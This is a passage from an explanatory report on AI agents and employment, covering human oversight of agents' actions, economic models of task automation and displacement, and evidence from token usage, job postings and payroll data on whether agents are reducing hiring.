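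The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people catch an agent's harmful actions. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, better Python programmers caught more silent defects, but people with more experience of agents did not. Anthropic's usage data, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises, suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as modest. These users may be interrupting at the right times, but they can do so only when they notice a problem.

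Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are software changes. But they argue that an explanation helps only if someone has the time and energy to think about it, and that it can make people trust a wrong answer. The research on prompts and displays supports both sides. People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but a clearer display also made them more confident in their mistakes.

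A third objection is that better-trained agents will no longer need close human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown this, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes. They add that training on human preferences cannot fix the problem if tired or overconfident people supply the preferences. Developers would first have to check people's approvals against independent evidence of whether the actions were right.

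An automated monitor can reduce the need for human approval even when the agent may be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks for matters that need no judgment, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Under both positions, people make fewer but harder decisions, so they will need enough information and time to make them well.

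## How agents could displace workers, and why they might not

The less often an agent has to stop for human input, the more labour it saves an employer. How many jobs are lost as a result depends largely on whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper, and on whether new work appears that people do better than agents.

### How agents widen the range of routine work

Shavit and colleagues expect agents to affect workers more than earlier AI systems did, mainly because agents are more adaptable. Older systems are good at some routine work. Agents can also adapt to unexpected conditions, gather the context they need and adjust to a user's preferences, so more tasks become routine enough to automate. For example, expenses software could already process a standard receipt, but a person had to deal with a hotel bill that exceeded the nightly cap. An agent that can look up the policy and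 write to the traveller can handle many such exceptions, which may have been the main reason for employing someone.

Some people may lose their jobs because agents can do everything the jobs involve. Others may keep their jobs but lose the advantage of having rare skills. If an agent lets any office manager draft a sound lease, a paralegal who spent years learning to draft leases becomes easier to replace and has less power to negotiate a raise. This harm would not appear in unemployment figures, because the paralegal still has a job.

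The white paper also describes benefits. Agents may improve education and help workers learn the skills for new jobs. They could also give individuals and small firms expertise that used to be scarce. A bakery that could never afford a tax lawyer, for example, might get good tax advice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has gone further and suggested that one person could build a company worth billions of dollars (Business Today, 2026). Shavit and colleagues are less sure that small firms will gain ground, because large firms can afford to run more agents and have private data to train them on. People without digital skills or access to the technology may also be left out.

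The white paper doesn't predict whether the gains or losses will be larger. Economists usually approach that question by looking at how firms divide tasks between people and machines.

### Tasks that machines take and tasks that people gain

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a set of tasks that either people or capital (machines and software) can do. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. Automation lets capital do tasks that people used to do. The resulting displacement effect reduces workers' share of the industry's income. Automation also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production increases demand for the tasks that people still do. A reinstatement effect occurs when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

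Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange the tasks in a line, from those where people have the least advantage over machines to those where they have the most. The line has length 1 and runs from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest case, labour's share of tasks, written Γ, is

Γ = N − I

If machines do nothing, I equals N − 1 and labour's share is 1. Automation that raises I by 0.3 reduces the share to 0.7. If new tasks then raise N by 0.1, the share rises to 0.8. The line's length is fixed, so each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom.

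Labour's share of income also depends on what each kind of work costs:

labour's share of income = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × (r/w)^(1 − σ))

Here r and w are the costs of machine and human work, adjusted for productivity, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is 1, labour's share of income equals its share of tasks. Workers' total pay is the value the industry produces multiplied by labour's share of income. Automation by itself always reduces that share, but total pay can still rise if production grows enough.

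New tasks have been an important source of work in the past. When machines took over farm work in the United States, factories and offices created new occupations. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that in the three decades before their paper, displacement was faster and reinstatement considerably weaker than in earlier decades. History therefore gives some reason to expect new tasks, but not to expect enough of them to offset displacement.

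### A worked example

Suppose the tax preparation firms in a town employ 100 people. Each return takes 100 tasks that cost $1 of labour each, so a return costs $100. Agents then take over 30 of the tasks at 50 cents each. The return now costs $70 for people and $15 for agents, for a total of $85, which is 15% less.

If customers bought the same number of returns, the firms would need only 70 people. But if the firms pass on the whole saving, customers may buy more. The elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly they respond to price. At e = 0 they buy the same number whatever the price, and at e = 1 they buy enough extra to keep their total spending the same. The number of people employed is

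70 × 0.85^(−e)

At e = 1, about 82 of the 100 jobs remain. Employment returns to 100 if e is about 2.2, and rises above 100 if e is higher. The result also depends on what the agents cost.

| Elasticity of demand | Jobs if agents cost 10% less than people | Jobs if agents cost half as much | Jobs if agents cost almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 76 | 84 |
| 1 | 72 | 82 | 100 |
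| 2 | 74 | 97 | 143 |
| 3 | 77 | 114 | 204 |

For the same 30 tasks, cheaper agents displace fewer people, because the price falls further and customers buy more. Acemoglu and Restrepo similarly warn that automation is most likely to reduce the demand for labour when machines are only slightly better than the workers they replace and those workers' wages were already low.

When e = 1, customers spend as much as before, and 82% of that spending goes to workers. The equation for labour's share of income also gives 82% when Γ = 0.7, r/w = 0.5 and σ = 0 (one task cannot substitute for another).

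New tasks could restore the lost jobs. Suppose the firms start advising customers on next year's taxes, which adds 15 human tasks to each return, and customers value the advice enough to buy as many returns at the higher price. Employment at e = 1 would then return to 100. If agents could do half of the new tasks, the firms would have to add 30 tasks to each return to get the same result. If agents could do all of them, the new tasks would restore no jobs.

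The example leaves out several things. If the firms keep the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and employment stays at 70. A single firm that cuts its price may grow quickly, but partly by taking customers from its rivals, who then need fewer staff. Customers who spend less on tax returns (about 8% less at e = 0.5) have more to spend on other things, which may create jobs elsewhere.

### The case for wide displacement

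Amodei is the most prominent person to argue that AI will displace workers on a large scale. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how Amodei's position has changed since.

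In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace less skilled workers first and then more skilled ones. He warned that this might create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid people. In May 2026 he was more optimistic, suggesting that people whose jobs were mostly automated would become far more productive at the remaining work. By June he was again warning that significant and enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", while arguing that governments and companies should do everything they could to minimise or prevent it. In November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) was still reporting his warning.

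The argument that agents could become a general substitute for human labour matters more than the exact figures. A power loom could weave but not keep accounts, so displaced weavers or their children could find work that the loom didn't threaten. Agents, however, can learn many occupations. If a company responds to cheap agents by inventing new tasks, agents may soon be able to do those too, in which case the reinstatement effect would be weak or brief. In the model, the limit of automation (I) would rise as fast as the frontier of new tasks (N).

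Anthropic (2026) accepts this possibility in the economic policy framework it published in June. Retraining helps workers only if there are other jobs for them to take, and the framework warns that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour across most of the economy, realistic combinations of retraining, job matching and help with moving may fail to restore full employment.

This argument applies mainly to work that people do on computers. An agent without a body can't bathe a patient or rewire a house, so people could move into nursing or electrical work, although many would find that hard. The argument also depends on agents becoming good enough at nearly all office tasks, including those that require someone to take responsibility or win a client's trust.

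Amodei's position lets him see closely what the newest models can do, but also gives him an interest in portraying them as powerful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggests that his optimism in May could reflect either new evidence or the political consequences of alarming people. Neither explanation would establish whether the forecast is right. The changes suggest that he is uncertain how the economy will respond, though he has been consistent about how capable AI will become.

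### The case for adjustment

Amodei's more optimistic remarks in May drew on the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that as steam engines became more efficient, Britain used more coal, because steam power became cheaper and people found more uses for it. Similarly, if AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal services may become cheap enough that many more people use them, and demand for lawyers could rise.

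Amodei described a job that is 90% automated, in which people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In the tax-return model, if agents did 90 of the 100 tasks at half the cost of people, a return would cost $55, and employment would recover only if e were at least about 3.9. If agents cost a tenth as much as people, a return would cost $19, and an elasticity of about 1.4 would be enough. So the paradox is much more plausible for very cheap agents, but it still depends on demand. Even if total employment recovered, some workers could be worse off. Lichtenberg points out that a larger legal market could be good for a firm's partners but bad for junior lawyers who lose their document review work.

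Another argument against displacement is that people will remain the bottleneck. Amodei cited Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. If agents do 90% of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the old speed, the job gets done at most ten times as fast. The person's contribution then becomes the scarce and valuable part.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) expresses this disagreement in a single model, which assumes that AI becomes ever more plentiful compared with human thinking. If AI complements human thinking, people remain the bottleneck and an increasing share of spending goes to the tasks they do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which work that machines cannot speed up becomes relatively expensive. If AI can broadly substitute for human thinking, physical capital becomes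 the bottleneck instead, and the share of income that goes to human work falls towards zero. These are long-run limits, and the model doesn't predict how fast an economy would approach them.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, thinks people are still a bottleneck. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory found no occupation on the US Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task. People who know more about a field also succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes mistakes. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. This is compatible with Amodei's longer forecast, since an agent that can do 80% of a job today may be able to do all of it in 2030.

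Firms may also adopt agents slowly. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) reports Anthropic research finding that people use AI for only a fraction of what it can do. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and changes in employment as separate stages, and a delay at any of them could delay job losses. A bank might have an agent that can check loan applications, wait a year for its lawyers to approve it, and then move the staff to other work. Slow adoption gives people more time, but it doesn't ensure that they will have other work when adoption is complete.

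In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that developers can also influence the result by aiming to augment people rather than automate their work. Machines built to imitate people become substitutes for them, he says, so workers lose bargaining power to whoever controls the machines. When machines instead let people do things they could not do before, people remain indispensable and can claim a share of the gains. Augmentation may also create more value, because it isn't limited to work that people already do. Brynjolfsson thinks engineers, executives and governments nevertheless have too strong an incentive to automate.

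This argument is about what companies should build, so evidence that they are automating jobs would not refute it. It applies to agents because, as Feng and colleagues point out, developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Anthropic's framework describes a similar choice for employers, who can use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or more output with the same people.

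Whether agents augment workers or automate their tasks doesn't determine how many people have jobs. An analyst who uses an agent to write reports twice as fast can leave a colleague without work if nobody wants more reports. And an employer who chooses augmentation may lose business to a competitor who finds automation cheaper.

Current use of AI is also mixed. In an Anthropic study of conversations from 2025, 52% of work on the Claude website involved augmentation, down from 57% in January of that year, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*. Productivity gains were largest on complex work, where people's direction and checking also mattered most. But the study classified only what users did in conversations with Claude, so it doesn't show what their employers did with the time saved. A translator who works through a document with Claude counts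 as augmented, even if the translation agency then hires fewer translators.

### AI systems that apply for jobs

The tax-return example assumes that people can move instantly to any existing job. Real workers have to find vacancies and compete for them. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for whole jobs.

The simulation has 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm starts with eight positions. Firms add positions when they expect another worker to bring in more than the worker costs, and remove positions they can't fill. People find vacancies slowly and make roughly one application each per period. Every AI system without a job applies to five firms per period, and the number of systems that can apply is effectively unlimited. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough, and choose the person if a person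 and an AI system cost the same. They dismiss a person when an AI system would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs.

AI's entry raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points when AI costs 70% of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when it costs the same as people.

| Cost of AI compared with the human wage | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | People dismissed per run | Positions after AI enters |
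|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 0 | 277 |

Cheaper AI displaces fewer people here for much the same reason as in the tax-return example. Firms expand from about 250 positions to 312 when AI costs 70% of the human wage, and people fill some of the new positions. If AI costs as much as human labour, firms expand much less, but AI systems still fill many of the vacancies.

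AI systems win these vacancies even though firms prefer people when the cost is the same, because firms can choose a person only if one has applied. AI systems apply in every period, never hold out for a higher wage and lose no applications to faulty screening. Their larger number of applications is not the main reason. When Fofanah reduced AI applications from five per period to one, unemployment at equal cost still rose by 8.5 points.

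When agents cost as much as workers, firms dismiss nobody and all the displacement comes from reduced hiring, so a law that made dismissals harder would not prevent it. When agents cost 70% as much, 7.2 of the 12.2 lost jobs come from dismissals and 5.0 from reduced hiring. Of the people dismissed, 94% eventually find work again, but they compete for vacancies with other job seekers.

The effect on unemployment also depends on demand. When AI costs 70% of the human wage, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points if the elasticity of demand is 1.5, but by only 0.7 points if it is 4. If firms cannot add or remove positions, unemployment rises by 23.7 points.

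Fofanah presents these results as showing a mechanism, not as a forecast for real markets. Wages are fixed in the simulation, so people cannot keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, and the results don't show how far pay might fall. Even without AI, there are only about 250 positions for 300 people. A single number represents what each AI system can do, so a system either qualifies for a whole job or does not. This assumption seems premature, because McCrory found that Claude cannot yet do all of any job. The simulation also includes no new tasks that only people can do.

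The finding that cheaper AI displaces fewer people also calls for caution, because AI enters the market at every price Fofanah tested. A real employer might not consider AI at all if it wouldn't save money. Lower prices would probably lead more firms to adopt AI and use it for more tasks, which could outweigh the benefit of expansion. The simulation better supports the narrower claim that AI can reduce people's employment without anyone being dismissed.

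### Demand, new tasks and speed

How much demand grows when prices fall probably differs greatly between kinds of work. Most households need only one tax return a year, however cheap it is, whereas a company might want far more software if the price fell by 90%. The same agents could therefore reduce the number of tax preparers and increase the number of programmers. Customers' past responses to small price changes are a poor guide to how they would respond to such a large one. Some economists who reviewed a model Anthropic published in September 2026 questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

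Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that model, which also treats jobs as bundles of tasks and compares three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives further figures.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with or by AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
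| Size of the economy compared with no AI | 1.6% larger | 8.3% larger | 32.4% larger |
| Unemployment | Little effect | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of income, now about 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Amodei's range of 10% to 20% unemployment is mostly above even the extreme scenario. In that scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people. Workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, although the economy is a third larger. Some reviewers thought this scenario was better seen as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible. The model excludes recessions, government responses and advanced robots, so it could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

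Whether new tasks help workers depends on how long workers keep them. When a task first appears, there are few records of how to do it well, which may give people an advantage over agents. A task that takes agents 20 years to learn can support a career, but if they learn it in six months, workers may not earn back what they spent on training. Checking agents' work could be a new task for people, but automated monitors already do some of it.

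The speed of displacement affects unemployment even if everyone who loses a job eventually finds another. If agents displace 1% of workers a year and each displaced worker takes six months to find a new job, about 0.5% of workers are unemployed for this reason at any time. If agents displace 6% a year and each search takes a year, the figure is 6%. Adding ordinary unemployment of about 4% would bring the total to about 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, without any permanent loss of jobs.

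Amodei warned in May that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could strain the economy's ability to adapt. Competition may add to this strain. Shavit and colleagues expect firms to adopt agents before checking them properly if they think their rivals are doing the same, and Anthropic's framework notes that a firm that slows down alone loses business to competitors.

The framework also distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market recovers, from a lasting fall in demand for human work. Both could produce the same unemployment rate in the first few years. They would differ in whether displaced people were finding new jobs and whether agents then took over those jobs too.

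## Whether agents are already reducing demand for workers

Agents came into wide use only in late 2025, so there is still little data on how they affect jobs, and most research on AI and employment covers chatbots or AI in general. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on agents so far. It examines whether companies whose share prices follow the growth of agent use later advertise fewer jobs.

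### The growth of agent use

Developers measure AI use in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Borri and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's token use. They counted a response's tokens as agentic if the response ended with a call to an outside tool, such as one that runs code or queries a database.

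| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 | 483.3 | 76.8% |

Agentic token use increased about 200-fold between September 2025 and September 2026. Agents' share of tokens overstates how often people use them, because each agent task uses so many tokens. In a sample of requests from June to October 2026, the average agent task used about 48,000 tokens and the average coding task 61,000, compared with 9,500 for other tasks. Agent and coding tasks therefore made up two-thirds of the tokens but only about a quarter of the requests.

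Anthropic describes a similar change among its own users in a 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. A year earlier, most use was conversation, but sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out by itself. The median chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has a single human prompt.

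### Measuring exposure with share prices

Few companies publish how much they use agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred each firm's exposure from its share price. For each firm they estimated the equation

weekly return on the firm's shares = α + β × growth in agentic tokens that week + γ × return on the whole market + error

Borri and colleagues call β the agentic beta. It measures how a firm's shares tend to move when agent use grows faster, after allowing for movements in the whole market. Weekly growth in agentic tokens has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical spread) of about 36%. If a firm's β is 0.01, its shares tend to return about 0.36 percentage points more in a week when growth is one standard deviation higher. The researchers re-estimated β every month from the previous 26 weeks of data.

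A high β means that a firm's shares tend to rise when agent use accelerates, so investors may expect the firm to profit from agents. A firm that investors expect agents to ruin would have a negative β, and the measure would count it as less exposed than a firm they expect to be unaffected. Because the measure ranks firms roughly from expected losers to expected winners, it is a reasonable way to look for firms that save on labour, but it is poorly suited to identifying firms that cut jobs because they are losing customers to agents.

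To check whether β is related to agents, Borri and colleagues searched companies' later financial filings. A firm one standard deviation more exposed than average was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in the next six months, compared with an average likelihood of 5.5%. This link would be surprising if β were only noise, though a firm can mention agents without using them.

### Fewer job advertisements

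The data on jobs come from Lightcast, a company that collects advertisements from job boards and employers' websites. Borri and colleagues matched 34.8 million US postings to 1,784 companies listed on the stock market. They measured growth in postings as

100 × [ln(1 + A) − ln(1 + B)]

where A is a firm's average number of postings per month over the following months and B is its average over the latest three months. A firm that goes from 300 postings a month to 294 has growth of about −2%.

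They then compared firms in the same month, allowing for industry, size, recent profits and other characteristics. A firm one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower posting growth over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine. The average firm advertises about 2,000 jobs in six months, so 2.11% is about 42 advertisements.

This comparison has a weakness, because a firm's prospects can affect both its share price and its hiring. Borri and colleagues therefore also studied the period after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 and a more capable model. The release included tools for delegating and monitoring longer tasks. The researchers used each firm's exposure as of three days before the release, so that investors' reactions to it could not affect the measure, and compared job postings in the following months with those from July to September.

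| Months ahead | Lower posting growth, all periods | Lower posting growth after the release | After the release, allowing for exposure to AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87% | 3.38% | 2.37% |
| 6 | 2.11% | 4.73% | 4.15% |
| 9 | 3.20% | 4.33% | 3.88% |

The three-month estimates could be due to chance, but the others probably are not. Borri and colleagues measured exposure to AI in general by the growth of all token use, spending and users. This exposure did not predict lower growth in job postings once they controlled for exposure to agents.

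From January 2024 until the release, there was no clear difference in posting growth between more and less exposed firms in any month. After the release, estimated growth was lower at the more exposed firms in every month through June 2026. This timing makes it less likely that those firms were already heading for slower hiring. A seasonal pattern is also unlikely, because the same firms had not fallen behind the previous winter.

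Much of the difference arose because postings grew at the least exposed firms but stayed nearly flat at the most exposed ones. Over the nine months after the release, average postings rose by about 7% at the least exposed quarter of firms and fell by about 1% at the most exposed quarter, before any adjustment for the firms' other characteristics.

### Which jobs firms stopped advertising

The decline was concentrated in jobs below senior level. The estimates in the next table cover the six months after the release and adjust for exposure to AI in general.

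| Type of posting | Difference in growth for a firm one standard deviation more exposed |
|---|---|
| Senior positions | −0.39% (could be chance) |
| All other positions | −4.54% |
| At least six years' experience required | +1.49% (could be chance) |
| Up to five years' experience required | −4.87% |
| Applicant expected to use AI tools | −0.17% (could be chance) |
| No mention of using AI tools | −5.23% |

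Postings that asked for two years' experience or more fell by 3.55%, about as much as those that asked for no more than a year's (3.34%). This suggests that people in the middle of their careers, and not only those looking for entry-level work, had fewer jobs to apply for.

Advertised wages rose slightly at more exposed firms, though after six months the difference could be due to chance. Borri and colleagues averaged the salaries in all of a firm's advertisements, and that average rises when a firm stops advertising junior jobs, even if it doesn't raise pay for any job. So this result does not rule out lower offers for particular jobs.

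### What else could explain the decline

Companies often advertise jobs because someone has left, so they need fewer advertisements if fewer people leave, even if the number of employees stays the same. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models appeared, job switching has fallen more among workers highly exposed to AI than among other workers. If staff at the exposed firms also became less likely to leave, part of the fall in postings would reflect fewer departures. That would still hurt people looking for work, but it would not mean that agents had replaced anyone.

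The study also covers only listed companies with enough postings to study, which account for about 18% of the advertisements in Lightcast's data. If the people these companies did not hire found jobs at small private firms, total employment might not change. The study compares firms with one another, so it cannot measure the effect on the economy as a whole.

Share prices are the hardest part to interpret. Exposure alone accounts for less than 1% of the variation in firms' posting growth after the release, so other influences could be large. Investors may have favoured companies that were good at controlling costs, and those companies might have slowed hiring that autumn anyway. The event study relies on the assumption that, without the release, similar firms with different levels of exposure would have followed the same path. The steady record before the release supports this assumption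 but cannot prove it.

The pattern across occupations is also puzzling. After the release, the estimated decline was larger in production and transport jobs (2.80%) than in management, business, science and arts jobs (2.27%), even though an agent that works on a computer can do much more of the work in the second group. The decline was no larger in occupations that other researchers rate as highly exposed to AI. It was largest among healthcare firms, and small and uncertain among technology and telecoms companies, where one might expect a coding agent to matter most.

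Agents could still be the cause if they help a company run its warehouses or clinics with fewer people in every role, for example by improving schedules. Comparing advertisements for the same occupation at different firms also gives a decline of 3.28%, so differences in the firms' mix of occupations cannot explain the whole result. But if agents were mainly taking over individual office tasks, the decline would probably have been larger in office jobs.

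AI can also reduce hiring without doing anyone's work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that some layoffs that employers have linked to AI appear intended to free up cash for AI investments. Data on job advertisements would look much the same whether employers froze hiring to pay for data centres or because agents could do the work.

### Young workers on company payrolls

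Brynjolfsson, who argued for augmentation in *The Turing Trap*, has worked with two Stanford colleagues on payroll records, which show who actually has a job. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises the August 2026 revision of their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* Their data come from the payroll company ADP and cover millions of US workers through June 2026.

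They found no widespread displacement across the economy. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

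Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, and little came from people leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist with their work.

The revision suggests a reason for the difference by age. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. For instance, a new accountant mostly knows the published rules, which a language model has also learned. An accountant with 20 years of practice may also know which clients tend to forget to report some income.

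Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They therefore describe what happened without claiming to have measured AI's effect.

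*You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports a similar pattern in government records. Employment of early-career workers fell by 12% over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Hiring began to fall immediately after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT. This timing suggests that AI was not yet doing the work, because few employers could have reorganised entry-level jobs around a chatbot within a few months. Some may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, or something else may have changed at about the same time.

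### How unemployment can stay low while hiring falls

In a March 2026 study, economists at Anthropic looked for the same effects in unemployment. They introduced "observed exposure", which measures how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. A task counts if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people use Claude for it enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. The measure also weights each task by the time workers spend on it. A bookkeeper who spends 40% of the week on tasks that Claude automates and 20% on tasks it assists with would have an observed exposure of 40% + 10%, or 50%.

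Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. The study compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among workers with no exposure, and found no clear change in the gap since ChatGPT appeared. It could have detected an increase in the gap of about one percentage point.

It did find a possible effect on hiring. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations fell 14% from its 2022 level, relative to unexposed occupations, but this result was only just statistically significant. There was no such decrease for older workers.

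McCrory likewise saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market as a whole in his July 2026 essay, which drew together 18 months of Anthropic's research. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June, that there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, and that updated figures still showed no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often automates. But McCrory noted that hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year. According to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), he considers it hard to separate AI's part in this from wider economic weakness.

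Low unemployment and a large fall in entry-level hiring can easily occur together. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers. Each year 100 people leave and employers hire 100 replacements, 40 of them aged 22. If nobody leaves before turning 26, there are 160 workers aged 22 to 25. Employers then cut hiring of 22-year-olds from 40 a year to 30 and change nothing else.

| | Before | Four years later | Change |
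|---|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | 160 | 120 | −25% |
| All workers | 1,000 | 960 | −4% |
| Workers dismissed | 0 | 0 | None |

Over the four years, 40 young people miss out on a job in this occupation. If 36 of them take other work or return to study, only four are unemployed, which is about 0.4% of the occupation's workforce. Anthropic's study would probably miss an effect that small. It might also not count those four in the right occupation, because the official survey records unemployed people by their previous job and many new graduates have never had one. Others may stop looking for work and so no longer count as unemployed.

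Low unemployment is therefore good evidence against mass layoffs, but weak evidence against displacement through reduced hiring. Fofanah's simulation produced this second form of displacement when AI cost as much as human labour. The 36 who found something else to do may still have lost out. For example, unemployment figures count a graduate who wanted to be an accountant and now works in a shop as employed.

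But the same figures fit less worrying explanations. Some young people whom employers did not hire may have kept jobs they already liked or found better ones in other fields. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and record what they earn.

### AI adoption without fewer jobs

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the workers' answers about their use of AI to official records of their pay and hours, then compared changes in earnings and hours between those who adopted chatbots and those who did not.

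Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, for either workers or workplaces. They could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Yet most employers in the exposed occupations had started chatbot initiatives, and many workers had new tasks, such as checking AI output. Some people who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

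The Danish result challenges the American findings on young workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the paper, also found no effect on early-career jobs or on people who used chatbots heavily. If Danish workplaces that adopted AI had stopped hiring graduates and kept everyone else, their total hours should have fallen, although the 2% margin could hide a small cut. Denmark's economy may have differed from America's in those years, or something other than AI may have caused much of the American gap.

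Growth within firms could be another reason for small overall effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reduced demand for workers in exposed occupations, but that firms adopting it became more productive and hired more people elsewhere. Overall employment changed only modestly.

They also found that, for the same average exposure, demand for workers holds up better when the exposure is concentrated in a few of a job's tasks. Suppose AI can do 30% of the work in each of two jobs. In the first, it can do three of ten tasks completely, so the worker can spend the saved time on the other seven. In the second, it can do 30% of every task, so the worker has no untouched task to move to.

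Hampole and colleagues measured exposure between 2010 and 2023, before agents became common. Borri and colleagues counted all of a firm's job advertisements, so their results should include any extra hiring elsewhere in the firm. The more exposed firms still advertised fewer jobs in total. Agents may therefore produce less offsetting growth than earlier AI did, or the growth may take longer than nine months. For example, a firm that saves money on its accounts department this year may not open a new branch until next year.

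### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, which former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published a much larger estimate in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) describe the findings in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people employers never hired.

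The estimate extends the 2005–2019 trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, and subtracts the actual 31.9 million, leaving a gap of about 1.5 million. The result depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment would have grown a quarter of a percentage point less each year after 2019 even without AI, the expected number would be about 600,000 lower, and the gap would shrink by more than a third.

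AI is only one possible cause of the rest. The researchers also point to higher interest rates, which make it more expensive for firms to expand, and to the end of the pandemic hiring boom. A company that hired two years' worth of analysts in 2021 might have needed none in 2023, whatever its software could do. White-collar employment began to fall more than two years before agents were widely used, so agents cannot have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it.

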